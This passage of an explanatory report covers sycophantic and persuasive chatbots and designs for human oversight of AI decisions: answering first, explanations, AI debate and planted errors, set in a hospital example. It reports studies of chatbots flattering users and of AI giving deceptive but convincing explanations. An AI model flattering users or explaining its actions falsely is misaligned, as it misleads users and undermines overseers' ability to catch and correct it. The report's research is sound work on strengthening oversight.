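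People are also bad at protecting themselves from flattery. Participants in these experiments rated the endorsing replies higher in quality and often described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a banner to warn some of their 2,610 participants that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot but didn't reliably make them less convinced that they were right.

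Warnings about hidden aims have produced mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing an intent to persuade reduced persuasion, while a label that only identified the chatbot as AI made no meaningful difference. Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds and didn't detect a weaker effect, though their test could have missed a moderate reduction.

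Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could ask questions to help people reason through a conflict instead of immediately validating them. Nobody has yet tested this on the same conflicts, but it might help because Cheng and colleagues found that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, and a question can easily bring that perspective back.

### Three tests for neutral questioning

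The cheapest test needs only a few human raters. Researchers would give a chatbot the pharmacist's case twice, changing only which way she leans. People with opposing views would then sort the questions by the option each one favors, without knowing which version prompted them. Out of ten questions that favor one side, the number favoring a report might look like this:

| Kind of questioner | She leans toward reporting | She leans toward silence |
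|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Has a hidden view | 8 | 8 |
| Flatters the user | 8 | 2 |
| Always challenges the user | 2 | 8 |

The Hong Kong coach and CONSIDER, the prototype that argues against whatever the user believes, both belong in the bottom row. The table also shows that checking whether reversed cases get mirrored questions isn't enough, because a chatbot that flatters everyone passes that check. The researchers also have to look at which side the questions favor.

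Researchers could also tell a chatbot about the same conflict from each person's side. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested verdicts this way on 1,591 conflicts. In about 25% of the pairs, its standard chatbot told both parties they were not in the wrong. Some conflicts are nobody's fault, so not all of these verdicts were mistaken, but a high rate suggests the chatbot sides with whoever is talking. If the chatbot asks questions instead, researchers could check whether the pharmacist and her colleague each have to consider how the other sees the matter.

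Another test would measure how the questions affect people who start with different views. Researchers would randomly assign people on each side either to talk to the chatbot or to reread the case, so they could subtract any change in views that happens without the chatbot. If people who favored silence move toward reporting, and people who favored reporting become surer, the questions have pushed both groups toward reporting.

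Questions can push people in one direction without being biased, because the reasons on that side may be better. The researchers should therefore write two versions of the case. In one, the labels are nearly identical and the hospital acts on reports. In the other, the labels are clearly different and the hospital uses reports only to punish staff. Good questions should move people toward reporting more in the first version than in the second. If people move just as far toward reporting in both, the questions are steering them regardless of the facts.

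The same experiment could compare questions with verdicts directly. Everyone would have the same facts, but some participants would get loaded questions and others a verdict, with the direction (reporting or silence) chosen at random. For each method, the difference in judgments between the two directions would measure how strongly it steers people.

In the last test, a week later, people would write the best argument for the option they rejected. People who favor that option would judge whether the argument fairly states their reasons, without knowing which chatbot the writer had talked to. People who were asked loaded or flattering questions should do worse than those who were asked balanced ones. A good score doesn't prove that someone judged independently, because they could learn the opposing argument and still have been led to reject it. But if the pharmacist decides to report her colleague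 and can't explain why a decent person might keep quiet, the chatbot's questions probably covered only one side.

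## Designing AI to strengthen human oversight

Suppose the pharmacist's hospital now buys an AI system that reads staff accounts of near misses and decides which ones to investigate, and the hospital asks her to check each decision. Her checking is a form of human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Her answers are still partly moral, since an investigation can protect patients but can also punish a tired colleague for one slip. Statistical independence now matters as much as personal independence, because a reviewer who copies the system's answers can't catch its mistakes.

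### What an independent reviewer adds

The numbers in this example are invented. The AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the pharmacist working alone is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Whenever they disagree, the case goes to a senior colleague. When both are wrong, they agree, so the error goes unnoticed. This happens in 2% of cases (0.1 × 0.2). They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens in 26% of cases (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8).

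Now suppose she copies the AI in a share *d* of cases and judges the rest independently. Then:

- errors that pass unnoticed = 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*)
- cases that go to the senior colleague = 0.26 × (1 − *d*)

| Share of cases she copies (*d*) | Errors that pass unnoticed | Cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 13% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even the last row has fewer errors than the pharmacist working alone, who would get 20% of cases wrong. This is the argument for having the AI give verdicts, since a hospital that can't take a second look at disagreements makes fewer mistakes by following the AI.

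Independent judgment helps only if the senior colleague settles disagreements well. The AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements per 100 cases, so a colleague who always sided with it would leave the hospital with a 10% error rate, the same as copying the AI. A colleague who settled 90% of disagreements correctly would reduce that to 4.6%. At ten minutes each, though, the 26 escalations would take more than four hours.

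Hiding the AI's answer from the pharmacist doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent, since some cases are hard for both. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and she is also wrong in half of those, errors pass unnoticed in 5% of all cases.

Nobody can observe *d* directly, because a reviewer who agrees after checking looks just like one who agrees out of habit. But the hospital can estimate it by planting wrong AI answers among the real ones. The pharmacist would miss a fraction 0.2 + 0.8*d* of the planted answers, so if she misses 60%, *d* is about 0.5.

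### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are features, such as the delayed verdict, that make people stop and think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) is the best-known test of forcing designs with AI. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Some people had no AI, and others saw its recommendation with an explanation. The rest used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited for it to appear, or saw it only if they asked. The analysis covered 199 people.

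| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Recommendation and explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, an ordinary recommendation eliminated 84% of the correct answers people would have given without it, compared with 45% for the forcing designs. In the worked example's terms, forcing lowered *d* from about 0.84 to 0.45.

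Yet forcing didn't raise accuracy overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so forcing apparently made them reject more good advice as well. People also found the forcing designs more complex. They trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them, though both differences could be due to chance. The study found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so its results can't be attributed specifically to answering first.

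Later tests have been less encouraging. According to the review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), when 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. That task is much closer to moral oversight than swapping ingredients. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

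In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar with AI suggestions. Some saw only part of the AI's explanation, which was meant to make them work out the rest. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw no explanation, but more often than people who saw all of it. Making people work harder evidently doesn't help if it also removes information they could have used to check the answer.

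People may also abandon their first answer for a convincing falsehood. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia as true or false, then let them revise their ratings after an AI gave its view. False explanations written by GPT-3, by now a very old model, swayed people more than honest ones did. They could also strengthen belief in false headlines more than a wrong label with no explanation. People who scored well on a test of reflection weren't reliably protected, but explanations that didn't logically support their conclusion were less convincing. Because everyone answered before seeing the AI's view, the experiment can't show whether doing so made them harder to mislead. The results are still a warning for overseers, because an AI system that has behaved badly may produce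 a false explanation of what it did.

When the pharmacist answers first, the hospital can save her answer and compare it with the AI's. Even if she then reads the AI's reasons and gives in, the disagreement is on record and can still go to the senior colleague. She might put less effort into a first answer if she knows she can change it, so the hospital should treat it as a decision in its own right.

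### Facts without a recommendation

Another approach is to leave out the recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each of three experiments tested a different kind of AI help. Participants answered one question about a fact before getting help, another with help, and a third afterwards without it. The table gives average gains over the first question. A gain of 1 would mean reaching a perfect score, whatever the starting score.

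| Help | Gain with the help | Gain afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| The same, after the person had answered | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No AI, only told whether they were right | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 |

All three kinds of AI help in the experiment improved people's choices. But only people who got an explanation without a recommendation learned significantly more than the comparison group, and a replication found the same. The AI might explain, for example, that avocados are a significant source of fat, and people then had to work out which meal that favored. Answering before seeing the AI's advice may preserve a check on the AI, but it didn't significantly improve learning, so this experiment gives no reason to expect it to make a reviewer more skilled.

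The experiments can't show whether explanations alone protect people from an AI's mistakes, because the AI was always right. People also had only two meals to choose from, so an explanation about avocados came close to a verdict. For the pharmacist, an AI that only explains would tell her that this is the third mix-up between the same two labels this year, without saying whether to investigate. Whoever picks the facts can still steer her, so such a system should be tested in the same way as a chatbot that asks questions.

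Explanations alone were also more helpful to people who enjoy thinking hard (a gain of 0.39 afterwards, compared with 0.26 for the rest). The same pattern appeared with forcing designs, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites it as a reason to consider differences between users. A hospital that gives every reviewer the same design may help its most careful reviewers most and its least careful ones hardly at all.

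### Why this option and not the other one?

An ordinary explanation lists what is good about the recommended option, while a contrastive explanation shows why it is better than a particular alternative. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that predicts which wrong answer a person is likely to favor and explains how the AI's choice differs. If the AI recommends running to someone who wants to lose weight and is likely to choose Pilates, the system might point out that running is a cardio exercise and Pilates isn't.

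In the experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with an AI that was right on 10 of them, then five more alone. A control group never had the AI.

| Help | Right with the help | Followed wrong advice | Right afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
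| Contrastive, with a predicted alternative | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrastive, after the person had answered | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the predicted alternative learned more than people who got ordinary explanations, were about as accurate while using the AI, and felt freer in their choices. But they were just as likely to follow wrong advice. The researchers point out that when the AI was wrong, the alternative it offered was even worse, so comparing the two couldn't lead anyone to the right answer. A system that sometimes offered a better alternative might do more to reduce over-reliance.

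Answering first did not protect people here. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people are especially persuaded by an explanation of why their answer is inferior, even when that answer is right. People liked this version least. They felt less competent and less connected to the AI than people in any other AI group, and less free than those who saw a contrastive explanation before answering. A reviewer who has to put up with this many times a day may look for ways around it.

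The researchers note that designs meant to make people think often take more time than a recommendation with an explanation. Their experiment shows little about slow, careful review, because they excluded anyone who spent more than two and a half minutes on any answer.

Predicting a person's likely mistake is difficult on moral questions, because the alternative to the AI's recommendation may not be a mistake. An AI could still explain to the pharmacist why it recommends an investigation instead of a private conversation with the colleague. That would at least give her a second option to consider, and she could judge whether the AI had compared the two fairly.

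### Support that works for one task and not another

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues compared several kinds of support on two kinds of problem. For both kinds of problem, groups of 20 students saw AI answers that were right on six out of ten questions.

The first problems were visual puzzles in which students had to find the missing piece of a pattern. Students working alone got 24.6% right, and every kind of AI help raised this to between 53.5% and 60.5%. Nothing added to the AI's answer made a detectable difference. Students who saw written explanations corrected the AI's mistakes least often (16.2%), and those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected them most often (37.5%), but this gap could be due to chance.

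On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, AI-written explanations were clearly best:

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
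| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students given AI-written explanations did better than the AI itself, which is what oversight is supposed to achieve. They also rated these explanations the clearest. Yet they missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. No group worked on these questions without AI, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes the students would have avoided on their own.

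One likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check a written argument line by line against a written question, but have to translate the words to check them against a picture. This would fit five earlier studies with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easier than working it out. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the logic questions, so the quality of the explanations may matter more than the type of task.

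The pharmacist's cases are written, which favors explanations. How easily she can check an explanation depends on its content. She can look up whether the rules cover this kind of near miss, but she can't look up whether an investigation would be fair to someone who has had a bad month.

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered visual puzzles and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed there after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. If the hospital escalated only the cases in which the pharmacist felt unsure, explanations could reduce escalations without reducing errors.

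### Two AIs that argue against each other

A single AI adviser presents one side, and a reviewer who knows less than the adviser may not notice what it leaves out. In a debate, a second AI argues for the opposite answer and has an incentive to point out omissions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that future research explore a similar dialogue, in which one agent defends the AI's choice and the other defends the choice a person would probably make.

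Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested the principle in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with people playing the AI's part. Judges answered hard questions about a text they couldn't read, relying on arguments and short quotations from people who could. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. The advantage shrank when an AI of that time argued instead of people, because debate did worse and the single adviser did better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help.

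The single adviser in the first experiment had to defend an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Most AI systems that a hospital would buy are right far more often, so a debate would have less to correct, and a skilled debater would sometimes argue for a wrong answer. One debater in the experiment always had the right answer to defend, but two AIs built on the same model can share a blind spot, like the AI mentors described earlier. On a contested moral question, winning the debate shows only that one side argued better. Debate seems most useful to her when the dispute is about what happened or what the rules say.

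### When the reviewer is the better judge

The worked example assumes that the AI is more accurate than the person checking it, but the AI is less accurate at some work that matters a great deal for oversight. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weak ones, which is hard to automate because nobody has an answer key.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored AI-written proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then scored them again. Models were tested on 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers, who hadn't taken part in that discussion, favored the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Every other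 model's result could have come from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

On this task, a researcher who copied the model would see their accuracy fall from 77% to 60%. If the two worked separately and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 45% of pairs, and the researcher would be right in 69% of those disagreements. Using the model as a second judge would therefore take up much of the researcher's time with false alarms. Showing the researcher the model's opinion first would be worse, because it could pull them toward the model's less accurate judgments. The models also made errors that people would have no reason to share. For some models, swapping the order of two proposals shifted the stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. A reviewer who works separately has a chance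 of catching such errors.

The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody yet knows which proposals would lead to useful research. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points either way. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance to think, since the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web.

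Judging by the researchers' procedure, asking reviewers how sure they are seems at least as important as having them discuss their judgments. Baig and colleagues report that agreement with other researchers rose from 53% to 68%, but the first figure covers all judgments before discussion and the second covers only strongly confident judgments after it. Across all judgments, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Among strongly confident judgments, it rose from 59% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

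### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already addresses overreliance on systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, such a system must come in a form that enables its overseers to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

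The Act requires companies to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, which is much less than requiring evidence that overseers catch mistakes. A company could arguably meet this requirement with a warning and some training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, and so not adequately addressing how design and context cause the bias.

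Experience in other fields suggests that awareness of bias won't be enough. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) argues that experts who assess defendants' mental health can't cure their own biases just by knowing about them, and that they need structured procedures imposed from outside. The warning banner about flattering chatbots, described earlier, lowered people's trust but didn't reliably change their judgments.

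The Act comes closer to requiring independence in one narrow area. Before anyone acts on an AI system's identification of a person, two people must separately confirm it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses the word "separately", which rules out one person countersigning another's decision. But both people start from the same AI match, so if both tend to trust it, they can make the same mistake even when they work separately.

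None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and managing staff, now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules apply from August 2, 2028. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Companies therefore have about a year to find out which designs work before the first rules take effect.

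### A procedure for the pharmacist's hospital

No single design did best on every measure, so the hospital should choose one for each kind of case. It could proceed like this:

1. **Test the AI and the reviewers separately.** Use old cases with settled facts, and let neither see the other's answers. This shows who is more accurate, and how often both are wrong on the same case.
2. **Match the help to the stakes, the time and the reviewer's skill.** The table below gives a starting point.
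3. **Save first answers.** When a reviewer answers before seeing the AI's view, record her answer, main reason and confidence, and use that answer to decide whether the two disagree.
4. **Escalate disagreements, along with a random sample of agreements.** The second reviewer should also answer before seeing what the others said. The sample matters because errors that pass unnoticed are all in cases where the reviewer and the AI agree. At *d* = 0.5 in the worked example, about 7% of those cases are wrong.
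5. **Plant errors.** Tell reviewers that some of the AI's answers are deliberately wrong, but not which ones, and correct them before anyone acts on them.
6. **Take the AI away at regular intervals.** Give reviewers new cases to judge alone, and compare the results with those from the first step.
7. **Change the design if the results are bad.** If reviewers miss many more planted errors than they would alone, they are copying. If their unassisted scores fall, they are losing skill.

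| Situation | Help for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Low stakes, little time | A verdict with a short reason |
| High stakes, little time | A temporary step that is easy to undo, such as setting aside the drug with the confusing label, then a verdict with the key fact to check, and a full review later |
| High stakes, enough time | The reviewer answers first, then sees the AI's verdict and reasons |
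| Inexperienced reviewer, practice cases | Facts without a recommendation, or contrastive explanations |
| The reviewer is more accurate than the AI | No AI verdict until her decision is final |

An AI verdict is acceptable in the first row because a mistake does little harm, and a reviewer who always copies the AI can still do better than one working alone. Inexperienced reviewers should practice on cases where nobody will be harmed if they are wrong. On live cases with high stakes, an experienced colleague should also give a separate answer until the inexperienced reviewer's test scores are good enough.

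One reviewer's results on planted errors will be imprecise. If the pharmacist misses 12 out of 20, her true miss rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 81%, which puts *d* between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. With 100 planted errors and the same miss rate, the range for *d* narrows to about 0.4 to 0.6. The hospital should therefore pool results across reviewers when it compares designs, and shouldn't discipline anyone over a few misses.

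Planting errors in moral cases takes extra care, because the hospital can't mark the pharmacist wrong for valuing loyalty more than its managers do. It should plant only mistakes that people with opposing moral views would all recognize, such as a misread rule, a detail from someone else's file, or a recommendation based on the colleague's hometown. Her results would show whether she checks the AI's facts and reasoning, but not whether she gives loyalty the right weight.

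Most of this procedure is extrapolated from tasks that aren't moral. The evidence for answering first comes mainly from choosing ingredients, and there is reason to doubt that it carries over, because three forcing designs failed on violence-risk decisions. The advice for inexperienced reviewers rests on short experiments about nutrition and exercise. The unassisted tests are based on tutoring research such as the trial by Bastani and colleagues, where help that raised students' practice scores lowered their exam scores. Judging first and discussing later has been tried on research proposals, which do involve contested judgments, but without clear evidence that discussion helped. The arithmetic behind escalation and planted errors works only where people can agree on what counts as a mistake, so it applies to the pharmacist's facts and rules but not to her hardest choices between patients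 and friends. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on moral decisions, so a hospital that adopts it should start by randomly assigning some cases to its old review process.
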